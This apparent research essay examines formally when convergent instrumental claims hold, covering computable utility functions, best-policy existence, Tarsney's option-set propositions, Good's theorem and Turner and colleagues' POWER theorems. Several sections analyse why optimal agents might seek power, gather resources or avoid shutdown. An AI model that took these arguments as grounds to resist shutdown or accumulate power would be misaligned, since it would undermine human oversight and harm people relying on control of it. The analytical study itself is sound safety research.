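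For some kinds of outcome, every computable utility function is bounded. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, study goals that score infinite histories, with finitely many possible actions and states at each step. They use a classic theorem with a short proof. A program that calculates the utility of an infinite history to within 0.1 has to return a value after reading finitely many steps. If there were no limit to how many steps it might read, we could build a history one step at a time, always choosing a next step after which there is still no limit, and the program would never return a value on that history. So there is some number $H$ such that the program always reads at most $H$ steps. There are finitely many histories of length $H$, so the program can return only finitely many values. The utility of every history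 is within 0.1 of one of them, so the utility function is bounded.

De Blanc's theorem therefore concerns computable utility functions only where outcomes are less restricted. His agents can perceive any whole number, so even a single perception has infinitely many possible values.

### A prize that grows while the agent waits

A bounded utility function doesn't guarantee a best policy. For example, an agent might be offered a prize that is worth $1 - 1/n$ if claimed at step $n$, and 0 if never claimed. Waiting one more step before claiming always adds $1/(n(n+1))$, so no step is the best one to claim at. Never claiming is no better than claiming at step 1, which is also worth 0. Randomizing doesn't help either, because any mixture of these plans has an expected utility below 1, and claiming at a late enough step is worth more.

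No alternative here has the largest expected utility, so we define opportunity cost with the least upper bound instead of the maximum. The least upper bound is the smallest number that no alternative's expected utility exceeds, which here is 1. Claiming at step $n$ then has a shortfall of $1/n$, and no policy has a shortfall of zero.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use essentially this example to show why they require utility functions to be continuous. Two histories can agree for a million steps and still differ in utility by almost 1, because the agent claims the prize soon afterwards in one and never claims it in the other. Continuity rules this out. For every infinite history $\omega$, it requires the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound of utility over all histories that share the first $n$ steps of $\omega$ to approach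 $u(\omega)$ as $n$ grows.

With finitely many actions and observations at each step, a continuous utility function always has a best policy. Some sequence of policies has expected utilities that approach the least upper bound. Infinitely many of these policies choose the same first action. Among those, infinitely many also agree on what to do after each possible first observation, and so on. These shared choices form a policy that, for any number of steps, matches policies in the sequence whose expected utilities are arbitrarily close to the bound. By continuity, later steps make less and less difference, so this policy's expected utility equals the bound. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) relies on a common special case, in which an agent maximises bounded rewards with discount weights that have a finite sum.

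There is more than one way to make the prize continuous. One is to set the value of waiting forever to 1, in which case the best policy is never to claim. Another is to shrink the prize by 10% at every step, so that claiming at step $n$ is worth $(1-1/n) \times 0.9^n$. The best policy is then to claim at step 4, when the prize is worth about 0.49. The way we make the prize continuous therefore affects what the agent does.

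Continuity is also a stronger condition than we need. An agent that gets utility 1 if a button stays pressed forever and 0 otherwise has a best policy, even though its utility function is discontinuous: releasing the button lowers utility from 1 to 0 however late it happens, even after a million steps. Problems arise when a history is much worse than others that agree with it for an arbitrarily long time, as with waiting forever for the prize.

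The continuity condition excludes no computable utility function when histories are infinite and each step has finitely many possibilities, because the theorem that Yang and colleagues use shows that all such functions are continuous. The utility function in the prize example isn't computable in this setting. A program reading the history in which the agent waits forever must estimate its utility after, say, 100 steps. It would give the same estimate if the agent claimed the prize at step 1,000, when it is worth 0.999, so the estimate can't be accurate for both histories.

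But suppose we number the outcomes, with 0 for never claiming and $n$ for claiming at step $n$. The utility function is now easy to compute, because the program receives "never" as the number 0 instead of as an endless record of the agent waiting. The function is also bounded, but there is still no best policy. Even a finite set of outcomes doesn't guarantee one. If a machine makes a paperclip with probability $1 - 1/n$ after $n$ steps of calibration, the only outcomes are paperclip and no paperclip, but the paperclip agent has no best policy.

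| What the utility functions rank | Is every computable one bounded? | Does every computable one have a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many outcomes | Yes | Only if the option set is suitable, for example when the agent has a fixed number of steps |
| Infinite histories with finitely many actions and observations at each step | Yes | Yes |
| Infinitely many numbered outcomes | No | No, even among the bounded ones |

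### Universal agents with other goals than reward

De Blanc's agent belongs to a family of idealised "universal" agents, which consider every environment that a program could generate. The best known is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It weights environments by program length on some reference machine and maximises expected discounted reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a more general agent whose utility function assigns histories values between 0 and 1, with AIXI as a special case. Wyeth and Hutter allow any continuous, non-negative utility function, on finite as well as infinite histories, and show that a best policy exists. They study agents whose goals can be chosen partly because AIXI would arguably seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it. A universality claim can therefore be stated for an agent that starts out almost completely ignorant of its environment,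 with a best policy for each of these utility functions. Wyeth and Hutter don't show that those policies have anything in common.

In their setting, how we interpret the end of a program's output matters for claims about self-preservation. Some programs stop producing observations, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the agent has to include them among its hypotheses. We can interpret the end of the output as the agent's death and assign a utility to the finished history, or as ignorance of what comes next and judge a policy by the worst continuation.

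Wyeth and Hutter give an example where these interpretations lead to different values. At every step, action 1 gives reward 1. Action 2 gives reward 2, but with probability 1/2 the environment ends before giving it. A reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 has value 1. If the end is interpreted as death, always taking action 2 has value 2/3, so action 1 is better. If the end is interpreted as ignorance, the worst continuation still gives reward 1 at every remaining step, because this environment has no lower reward. Always taking action 2 then has value 4/3, so action 2 is better.

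So the same utility function over infinite histories can favour avoiding the end of a program's predictions or risking it, depending on how we treat histories that stop there. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this end tends to coincide with death, and they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Anyone who claims that most universal agents protect themselves has to choose an interpretation of the end first, and whether the claim holds may depend largely on that choice.

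### One more joule

Arbital's condition for using every joule is that for every plan, there is a better one that uses one more joule. This condition has the same problem as the prize. If the supply of energy is unlimited, it implies that there is no best plan. An agent that always switched to the better plan could gather energy forever without making a single paperclip.

If the supply is finite, the condition can hold only for plans that leave at least one joule unused, and any best plan must leave less than that. Arbital presumably assumes a finite supply, because it counts only the stars an agent could reach before they cross the cosmological horizon.

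The corrected condition still doesn't guarantee that a best plan exists. If an agent can use all the energy and choose when to claim the growing prize, infinitely many plans use all of it, and none is best.

When no best policy exists, a convergence claim can instead require that, for some $\varepsilon > 0$, every policy with a shortfall below $\varepsilon$ lies in $X$. In the prize problem, leaving aside policies that toss coins, "claim the prize after step 100" passes this test with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, while "claim at an even step" fails it for every $\varepsilon$. Requiring only that every policy outside $X$ be worse than some policy in $X$ is too weak. Every policy that claims at an odd step is worse than some policy that claims at an even step, and the reverse is also true, so the agent would "converge" on both.

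### Best policies that no program can find

A best policy can exist without being computable, even if the utility function is computable. Suppose the environment shows the agent a number $n$, with probability $2^{-n}$, and the agent then chooses A or B. Each is normally worth 1/2. But if the $n$th computer program halts at step $t$, then A is worth an extra $2^{-t}$ if the program returns 0, and B is worth an extra $2^{-t}$ if it returns 1.

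We can calculate these utilities to within $2^{-k}$ by running the $n$th program for $k$ steps. A best policy exists, since for each $n$ the agent only has to choose the better of two options, or either one if they tie. But no program can carry out such a policy. Given any program that makes the choices, we can write a second program that computes the first program's choice when given the second program's number. The second program returns 1 if that choice is A and 0 if it is B, so either choice is wrong.

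Ties cause the difficulty. If the $n$th program halts, we'll eventually find out which option is better. If it runs forever, the two options are equally good, but we can't in general know that it is safe to stop waiting. *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (2025) describes the same contrast for numerical optimisation, where a unique solution is computable, but when there are several solutions, some or all of them may not be.

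Leike and Hutter show that when an environment's probabilities and the discount are computable, an exactly best policy is "limit computable". This means a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though it may never be able to tell that it has settled. If we accept a shortfall of up to $\varepsilon$, an ordinary program can compute a policy. In the example with A and B, six steps are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, because a program that hasn't halted by then can make a difference of at most $2^{-7}$, or about 0.008.

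AIXI doesn't benefit from this as much. No computable policy is exactly best for it on any reference machine, because a computable environment could simulate that policy and give a reward only after the agent deviated from it. For some reference machines, even the near-best policies are uncomputable.

We also can't always approximate the best value when utility doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the history. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) considers agents that maximise average reward over an infinite future and can't observe the state of their environment. No algorithm can approximate the best value to within a given error for all such problems. A discounted agent doesn't have this problem, because ignoring its distant future changes its expected utility only slightly.

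Computing a near-best policy may not reveal whether the best one lies in $X$, because two policies can have almost the same expected utility even though only one gathers resources. Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) found in *Computability of Optimizers* that for several well-known problems in artificial intelligence, finance and information theory, no program can locate the optimum even to within a certain constant error. We can prove a theorem about all the optima without locating each one. But anyone who tests a universality claim by computing best policies for a sample of utility functions should expect near-ties that the computation can't settle.

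### Fixed limits and the policies a search can find

Most of these problems disappear if the agent has a fixed number of steps, with finitely many actions and observations at each. There are then finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them is best. If the utilities and probabilities are also rational numbers, a program can compare policies exactly and recognise ties. With two actions and two observations, there are 128 deterministic policies for three steps and about $9 \times 10^{307}$ for ten. Working backwards from the last step avoids listing every policy, but the number of histories still grows from about a million for ten steps to about $10^{60}$ for a hundred.

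A time limit also makes the class of utility functions easier to handle. No program can list exactly the programs that compute a utility function, and checking whether a given program does so is a form of the halting problem. With finitely many outcomes, we can run each program on every outcome for, say, a million steps and discard it if it hasn't finished. This discards slow programs but not necessarily the functions they compute, because a table that lists the utility of every outcome is a fast program for the same function. But the table may exceed Arbital's limit of 1,000 bits, so a function whose only short programs are slow would drop out of the class.

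If the agent's own computing time is limited, the theorem becomes a claim about the best policies the agent can find, which depend on how it searches. For example, suppose the diamond agent in the workshop starts with the policy "build at once, and make paperclips if the power is ever on", and changes one decision at a time, keeping a change only if it raises expected utility. The starting policy is worth 0 to this agent. Connecting the power but still making paperclips is also worth 0, and so is planning to make diamonds but still building at once. No single change helps, so the agent never connects the power. The paperclip agent starts from the same policy and connects the power immediately, because this raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8. The two agents don't converge under this search method, but trying every policy would lead both to connect the power.

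Stating the theorem with a margin is more informative than stating it for a particular search method, because a method that only considers policies in $X$ would make $X$ convergent for every utility function. If every policy outside $X$ falls short of the best value by at least $\varepsilon$, any method that gets within less than $\varepsilon$ of the best value will find a policy in $X$. In the workshop, the margin is 0.3 for the paperclip agent and 0.8 for the diamond agent. As agents search better, $\varepsilon$ can be smaller and more utility functions meet the condition, which supports the expectation on Arbital that convergence increases with ability.

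We then need a guarantee that the search gets that close, and limiting the time it takes to evaluate utilities doesn't provide one. For example, a lock with two buttons might open for only one of the $2^{100}$ possible sequences of 100 presses. A program that stores the combination can check a sequence quickly, but an agent that can only try sequences and see whether the lock opens will almost certainly never find the right one. Arbital's requirement that the search be feasible excludes such cases, but what counts as feasible again depends on the search method.

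## Proving the claim for every utility function

The strongest universality claim covers every utility function, so it needs no weighting over them. To find when it is true, we can compare two positions that an agent could move to, S and T, where T leaves more options open. We want to know when every agent does at least as well in T as in S, and when every agent does strictly better.

### Two simple counterexamples

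An agent that assigns every outcome a utility of 0.5 gets 0.5 whatever it does, so it gains nothing from T in any environment. A very short program can compute this utility function. We therefore have to either exclude constant functions, as Tarsney does by giving them probability zero, or claim only that T is at least as good as S.

Now suppose that S always leads to outcome 1, while T offers a choice among outcomes 2 to 1,000. An agent that assigns 1 to outcome 1 and 0 to everything else prefers S, and adding more outcomes to T won't change that. This time we need to assume something about the situation, namely that T keeps outcome 1 available without any loss of utility.

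Excluding this agent's utility function wouldn't help, because there are many others like it. Gallow proves that if two acts lead to different lotteries, infinitely many utility functions favour each act over the other. Some set of outcomes must be more probable under the first act than under the second. Any function that assigns one number to the outcomes in that set and a lower number to all the others favours the first act. The same argument with the acts swapped gives functions that favour the second. If the two numbers are rational, the function is computable. One of Gallow's agents wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so improving its own mind or stockpiling resources first would delay the delivery.

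### When one option set contains another

With three outcomes, say paperclips, diamonds and a wrecked workshop, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle with one outcome at each corner. A corner gives its outcome probability 1, a point on an edge gives the opposite corner's outcome probability zero, and the centre gives each outcome probability 1/3. For any non-constant utility function, lotteries with the same expected utility lie on a straight line, and the lines for different values are parallel. The agent picks the point in its option set that is furthest in the direction of rising utility.

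Suppose the workshop's machine produces each of the three outcomes with probability 1/3. Without any controls, the agent has only this lottery, so its option set is the centre of the triangle. If the machine has a knob that shifts a probability of up to 1/6 from diamonds to paperclips, the option set is a short line segment starting at the centre. If it has a full control panel, the agent can raise any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/4 each. By tossing coins, it can also reach every mixture of these lotteries, so its option set is a small triangle around the centre.

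| Utilities of paperclips, diamonds, wreck | No controls | Knob | Control panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tarsney's Proposition 1 covers the knob. If T offers every lottery that S does, no agent does worse in T, because its best lottery in S is still available. If T also offers a lottery that S lacks, some agents do strictly better. We can draw a straight line with the extra lottery on one side and all of S's lotteries on the other, and a utility function that rises across this line toward the extra lottery favours it. (With more outcomes, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane.) Small changes to the function don't reverse this preference, so a random agent has a positive probability of strictly preferring T and no chance of strictly preferring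 S. The larger option set is therefore strictly convergent, but not absolutely, since the diamond agent gains nothing from the knob.

The separating line also shows that T must contain S. If S offered a lottery that T didn't, some utility function would rank that lottery above everything in T. We could choose rational values for this function, because small enough changes to its values wouldn't affect that ranking either. So in a finite tree where agents may toss coins, T is at least as good as S for every computable utility function exactly when T offers every lottery that S does.

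### When one option set surrounds another

Proposition 2 covers the control panel. Suppose every lottery in S lies in the interior of T's option set, meaning that T also contains all lotteries within some small distance of it. Then every agent with a non-constant utility function does strictly better in T. To prove this, take the agent's best lottery in S. Since the agent's utility function isn't constant, moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves this lottery. If the move is small enough, the improved lottery is still in T. In the example, the panel adds a quarter of the difference between the agent's highest utility and its average utility.

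This condition can't be weakened much either. If a lottery in S lies on the boundary of T's option set, we can draw a line through it with all of T's option set on one side. An agent whose utility rises towards that line gains nothing from T. In particular, no position can surround S if S contains a lottery on an edge of the full triangle. For example, suppose an agent in S can rule out a wreck. If it values paperclips and diamonds equally and dislikes only the wreck, it can already get its maximum utility in S.

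### Survival

Proposition 1 applies to survival only if we suppose, as Tarsney does, that a living agent could get the same lottery as a destroyed one by doing nothing. He says this takes "a modicum of idealization". In practice, a running machine uses electricity even when it does nothing, and people may behave differently because it is there.

The supposition also fails if outcomes record whether the agent exists. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to die and which can do so immediately. Surviving for now leaves it no worse off if it can destroy itself later and doesn't mind the delay, but rules out its best outcome if it wants to die as soon as possible.

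Even when survival keeps every option open, it may not be strictly better for every agent. Suppose destroying the agent would guarantee that nobody ever made another paperclip. The lottery after its destruction then lies on an edge of the triangle, and an agent that wants only to prevent paperclips gains nothing by surviving.

### Free information

Good's theorem (I. J. Good, 1967) states that an expected utility maximiser never loses on average by making a free observation before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as forerunners.

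Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with an even-money bet of one dollar on a horse. Suppose a tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the horse's chance of winning is 0.8 after a forecast of a win and 0.4 after a forecast of a loss. Without the tip, the horse's chance is 0.6 and the bet has an expected value of $0.20. Someone who listens to the tip will bet only if it forecasts a win. The bet is then worth $0.60, and this happens half the time, so the expected value with the tip is $0.30.

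The general proof compares choosing an act before observing with choosing it afterwards. An agent that chooses before observing gets the highest average utility that any single act offers. An agent that observes first can pick the best act for each result, so it gets the average of the highest utilities, which is never lower. Proposition 1 gives the same result, since the agent can ignore what it learns, but the information may be worth nothing. This would happen if the horse still had a 0.6 chance of winning after a tip that it would lose, because the agent would bet either way.

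Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (2022) extends the result to evidence that changes an agent's probabilities without making anything certain. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for agents that act repeatedly, showing that access to more past observations can't lower the expected value of the best action.

Learning is "free" only if it requires no money and, as Ahmed and Salow explain, takes no time and forgoes no other opportunities. It must also not spoil any of the options. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone who can read a plot summary before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. After reading the summary, this person can no longer read the novel in suspense, so they do better without it.

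The theorem can also fail when somebody has predicted the agent's choice. In an example of Gallow's, a perfect predictor gave an agent 100 paperclips yesterday if it predicted that the agent would hand one back today. The agent chooses whatever it would be most pleased to learn that it had chosen. If it knows the prediction, it already knows whether it received the 100, so it keeps the paperclip. The predictor foresaw this and gave it nothing. If it doesn't know the prediction, it hands one back, because doing so is a sign that it received the 100. It would therefore give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, which leaves it with 9. An agent that could commit itself to handing one back whatever it learned would end up with 99. So the information doesn't remove the best policy from the tree, but an agent that can't commit itself won't follow that policy once it knows the prediction.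 *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee breaks down more generally in games where an agent's actions change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about.

Ahmed and Salow also question whether looking always helps when observation is inexact. They imagine an unmarked clock with 60 positions, which a viewer can read only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the viewer pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the position is even, and loses. If the position is even, the viewer bets on odd and also loses. Looking therefore always leads to a losing bet, while someone who doesn't look won't bet at all. The example assumes that the viewer can't tell exactly which positions the glance has left open, since otherwise the viewer could infer that the hand points to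 the middle one. Ahmed and Salow accept that this assumption is open to dispute.

### Money and other resources

Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power expand an option set in every direction, so that Proposition 2 applies. But a richer agent keeps all its old options only if it can act exactly as it would have without the money and everyone else treats it as they would have before. Thieves and tax collectors probably won't treat it the same way. The agent gains in every direction only if it can also use the money to make any outcome more likely, and money doesn't help an agent that wants to finish a task without spending any.

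These conditions cover having the money but not getting it. If outcomes include how the agent spends its time, pursuing money removes options as well as adding them.

### Infinitely many outcomes

Tarsney's proofs assume finitely many outcomes, and no option set surrounds another when there are infinitely many. To surround a lottery, an option set would have to let the agent lower the probability of any outcome by some fixed amount. But the probabilities add up to 1, so with infinitely many outcomes, some always have a probability smaller than that amount.

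A different condition, which isn't in Tarsney's paper, avoids the problem. Suppose that for some $e$ above 0, an agent in T can take any lottery available in S, multiply every probability by $1-e$, and add $e$ to the probability of any outcome it chooses. The control panel allows this with $e = 1/4$. Each probability falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and the chosen outcome then gains 1/4.

Let $V_u(S)$ and $V_u(T)$ be the least upper bounds of the expected utilities the agent can reach in each position, and let $\sup u$ be the least upper bound of its utility function. Then for every bounded $u$,

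$$V_u(T) \ge (1-e)\,V_u(S) + e\,\sup u$$

To prove this, we choose a lottery in S with expected utility arbitrarily close to $V_u(S)$, and an outcome with utility arbitrarily close to $\sup u$. Giving that outcome the extra share produces a lottery in T with expected utility arbitrarily close to the right-hand side.

T is therefore better by at least $e(\sup u - V_u(S))$, which is positive unless $V_u(S) = \sup u$. Equality holds when u is constant or when the agent can already do as well as possible in S. The result holds for every bounded utility function, computable or not.

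Statisticians use the same mixture to describe a probability distribution they don't fully trust. An example in *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) takes 80% of a known distribution and lets the other 20% be any distribution. *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (2016) uses the corresponding formula, which combines an ordinary upper bound on an expectation with the maximum of the function. In both papers, the unknown part of the mixture expresses doubt about the right probabilities, whereas here the agent chooses that part.

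Suppose $e = 0.01$, $V_u(S) = 0.6$ and $\sup u = 1$. The formula guarantees that T is worth at least 0.604, so it justifies a cost of only 0.004. If the agent instead has to risk an outcome worth 0 to reach T, it justifies a risk of about 0.66%. The figures depend on how much the agent can already achieve:

| Value of S | Guaranteed value of T | Justified cost | Justified risk of an outcome worth 0 |
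|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.009 | 8.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.004 | 0.66% |
| 0.99 | 0.9901 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

An agent might accept more risk than this, because T may be worth more than its guaranteed value. But if moving to T carries any fixed risk, we can no longer make the claim for every agent. With a risk of 0.1%, the claim is guaranteed only for agents for which S is worth less than about 0.909, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and the bad outcome 0.

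If utility has no upper bound and S has a finite value, then T has infinite value however small $e$ is, so the agent would accept any risk short of certainty to reach T. Restricting utility to bounded functions avoids this conclusion.

The condition is demanding because it covers "any chosen outcome". An extra million dollars might let an agent raise the probability of many outcomes by 1%, but not the probability that every star in the galaxy becomes a paperclip factory. Suppose the agent can give the extra 1% only to outcomes worth at most 0.5 to it. T might then be worth 0.599, which is less than S. If every lottery available in S is also available in T, such an agent loses nothing by moving to T, but it may not gain anything.

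### Absolute and near-absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Its option set is the whole triangle, so it is at least as good as every other position for every agent. It surrounds only positions in which the agent can't rule out any outcome, because the option sets of all other positions touch an edge of the triangle.

Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but Tarsney argues that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in an option set make only small differences to its value. Suppose an agent could give any outcome a probability of at least 0.99. If its utilities lie between 0 and 1 and its favourite outcome is worth 1, this position is worth at least 0.99. An agent whose present position is worth 0.6 would give up 0.39 in utility to reach it, or accept a 39% risk of an outcome worth 0. A 1%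 share justifies a risk of only 0.66%, so this prediction is much stronger. But an agent whose present position is worth 0.995 might refuse near-absolute power even if getting it involved no risk or sacrifice.

Tarsney describes near-absolute power as the ability to bring about "nearly any" outcome with near-certainty. "Nearly any" isn't enough for a claim about every utility function. If an agent can bring about all but one of a million outcomes but values only the missing one, its power is worthless to it. For such a claim, then, leaving out even one outcome entirely can't count as a small change to the option set.

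Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to it. Pursuing power in such a world is usually risky and rules out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life.

### How seldom real choices qualify

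Because most choices involve trade-offs like this, Tarsney defends his results only as useful idealisations, like theorems about games that repeat forever.

The idealisation is more useful for bounding an agent's losses than for predicting its choices. If every lottery in S can be matched in T except for a probability of at most 0.001, no agent with utilities between 0 and 1 loses more than 0.001 by moving from S to T. But agents that gain nothing from T may still stay in S to avoid that small loss.

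Gaining power over people can also close options. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might leave an agent with fewer options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. For example, an agent that wanted to win a fair election couldn't do so after abolishing elections.

If outcomes record which act produced them, no act can keep all the options that another offers, and the policy-matching function is always a counterexample. This holds even for an agent with absolute power. Gallow imagines an agent that has, for each possible outcome, an act that guarantees it, plus one act that leaves the outcome to chance. If the agent cares only about the outcome, leaving it to chance is never better than all the other acts. But if the agent prefers not to know what the future holds, leaving it to chance may be the best act.

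Gallow thinks real agents face decisions of this kind, since an agent might care about what it does as well as what results. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might not want to take time off to seize resources. For any act in such a decision, infinitely many utility functions make it strictly better than every alternative. These exceptions aren't rare under Gallow's assumptions about random utilities, because a random agent with three available acts has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given one.

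## Proving the claim for most utility functions by relabelling outcomes

A position T is at least as good as S for every utility function only if T offers every lottery that S does, and few real choices meet that condition. To prove that T is at least as good for most utility functions, it is enough to show that T offers a relabelled copy of S's lotteries, meaning the same lotteries with some outcomes exchanged.

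### Six ways to assign three values

Suppose option A leads to outcome 1, while option B leaves a choice between outcomes 2 and 3. A utility function can assign the values 3, 2 and 1 to these outcomes in six ways:

| Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

These six functions form an orbit, the set of all utility functions we can get from one of them by reassigning its values among the outcomes. Four of the six favour B, whichever three different values we use. If two values are equal, the orbit has only three members. With values 1, 0 and 0, one member favours A and two favour B. With values 1, 1 and 0, one favours B and the other two are indifferent.

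We can show, without listing the orbit, that at least as many of its utility functions favour B as favour A. An agent that prefers A values outcome 1 above both of the others. If we exchange its values for outcomes 1 and 2, it values outcome 2 most and prefers B. Different functions remain different after the exchange, so each function that favours A is paired with a separate one that favours B. This result is weaker than "four out of six", but the argument also works when there are too many outcomes to list.

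The relabelling argument also applies directly to computable utility functions. With finitely many outcomes, every member of a computable function's orbit is computable, because a program can relabel the outcome it receives before calculating the utility. A result that holds in every orbit therefore covers the computable functions, which a result about "almost every" function might miss. It gives a majority of all computable utility functions under any weighting that treats the members of each orbit equally. For example, we can give the orbits weights that add up to 1 and divide each orbit's weight equally among its members. A simplicity prior doesn't treat the members equally, because relabelling can make a function's shortest program longer.

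### Counting visits to states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The agent gets a reward $R(s)$ whenever it is in state $s$, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions you can get by permuting its rewards among the states.

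Let $e_s$ be a list of numbers with a 1 for state $s$ and a 0 for every other state. An agent that starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ has the discounted visit distribution

$$f^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, E[e_{s_t}]$$

where $s_t$ is its state at step $t$. This gives the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits counting for less. For example, if the agent starts in state $x$ and alternates between $x$ and $y$, and $\gamma = 1/2$, its visits to $x$ count for $1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + \ldots = 4/3$ and its visits to $y$ for 2/3. The value of a policy is the sum, over states, of discounted visits times reward.

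The only relevant feature of a position $s$ is therefore the set $F(s)$ of visit distributions the agent can bring about from it. This set serves as the option set, but only for agents whose utility is a discounted sum of state rewards.

### The formula for POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging the best value an agent could attain over many reward functions, and write the result in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday notion. If $D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions with bounded rewards, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of an optimal policy from $s$, then

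$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_{R \sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can no longer affect the reward for its current state. The weights on future rewards add up to $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \ldots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is the best attainable weighted average of future rewards, averaged over reward functions.

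If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which it can move to either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. But POWER depends on $D$. If $D$ always rewards only the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER. A general theorem therefore has to account for relabelling the states in $D$, so Turner and colleagues extend the definition of an orbit from single reward functions to distributions.

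### When one set contains a copy of another

$F(T)$ contains a copy of $F(S)$ if we can exchange some pairs of states, leaving the rest alone, so that every visit distribution in $F(S)$ becomes one in $F(T)$. In that case, T has at least as much POWER as S for most distributions, at every discount rate. "Most" means that in the orbit of any bounded distribution, at least as many members give T strictly more POWER than S as the reverse. (The copy may leave out visit distributions that are never uniquely best, such as alternating between two states when the agent could stay in either.)

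The proof applies the exchange of outcomes 1 and 2 on a larger scale. Suppose S has more POWER than T under $D$, and let $D'$ be the distribution after the exchange. T has a copy under $D'$ of every option S has under $D$, so T has at least as much POWER under $D'$ as S had under $D$. Repeating the exchange restores the original labels, so S has at most as much POWER under $D'$ as T had under $D$. T therefore has more POWER than S under $D'$, and each distribution that gives S more POWER has its own partner that gives T more.

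A second theorem says that if the options after action $a$ contain a copy of the options after action $b$, then $a$ is optimal at least as often as $b$, in the same sense of "most" and at every discount rate. This requires that the agent can reach the states that follow $a$ and $b$ only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent one, at the fork. Otherwise, swapping the states could also change the value of a third action. When $a$ offers something extra that is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse claim, that $b$ is optimal at least as often as $a$, fails for every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent crossing a room would tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it permanently removes options.

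### Two rooms and shutdown

In their main example, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room, or shut down permanently. It can't come back from either room. Each room has an entrance, where the agent spends one step, and an upper and a lower state, which it can move between. The agent can stay in either of these two states in the right room but only in the lower one in the left room, so it can visit the left room's upper state at most every other step.

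If we exchange each state in the left room with its counterpart in the right room, every plan for the left room becomes a plan for the right room. The right room also allows the agent to stay in the upper state. Going right is therefore optimal at least as often as going left in every orbit, at every discount rate. POWER shows the same advantage. With uniform rewards, the lower right state has a POWER of 2/3, and the lower left state has

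$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$$

which is about 0.61 when $\gamma = 1/2$ and falls towards 0.58 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The off state has 1/2.

The same theorem doesn't apply to the choice between a room and shutdown. An agent that shuts down is in its final state from the next step onward, but an agent that enters a room must first spend a step at the entrance, so no exchange of states turns a plan for shutting down into a plan for entering a room.

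Turner and colleagues therefore prove only for $\gamma = 1$ that agents tend to avoid shutdown. In that case, agents maximise their average reward over an infinite future. This average depends only on the states that the agent keeps visiting, so a single step at the entrance doesn't affect it. The paper shows that for most reward functions, an optimal agent doesn't settle permanently in any given state. It might still pass through that state, as a robot might cross the centre of a room without stopping. But an agent can't leave the off state once it has entered, so it has to avoid entering at all.

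In the example, the agent can stay in any of four states: the off state, the lower left state and both inner states on the right. If all the rewards differ, each of these is the best of the four in a quarter of the orbit, so at most a quarter of agents shut down. With independent uniform rewards, 47% go right, 29% go left and 24% shut down. Turner and colleagues ask whether a million possible exchanges would produce a stronger tendency than one. More exchanges do strengthen the tendency in this simple case, because at most one agent in $k+1$ shuts down when there are $k$ other states to settle in.

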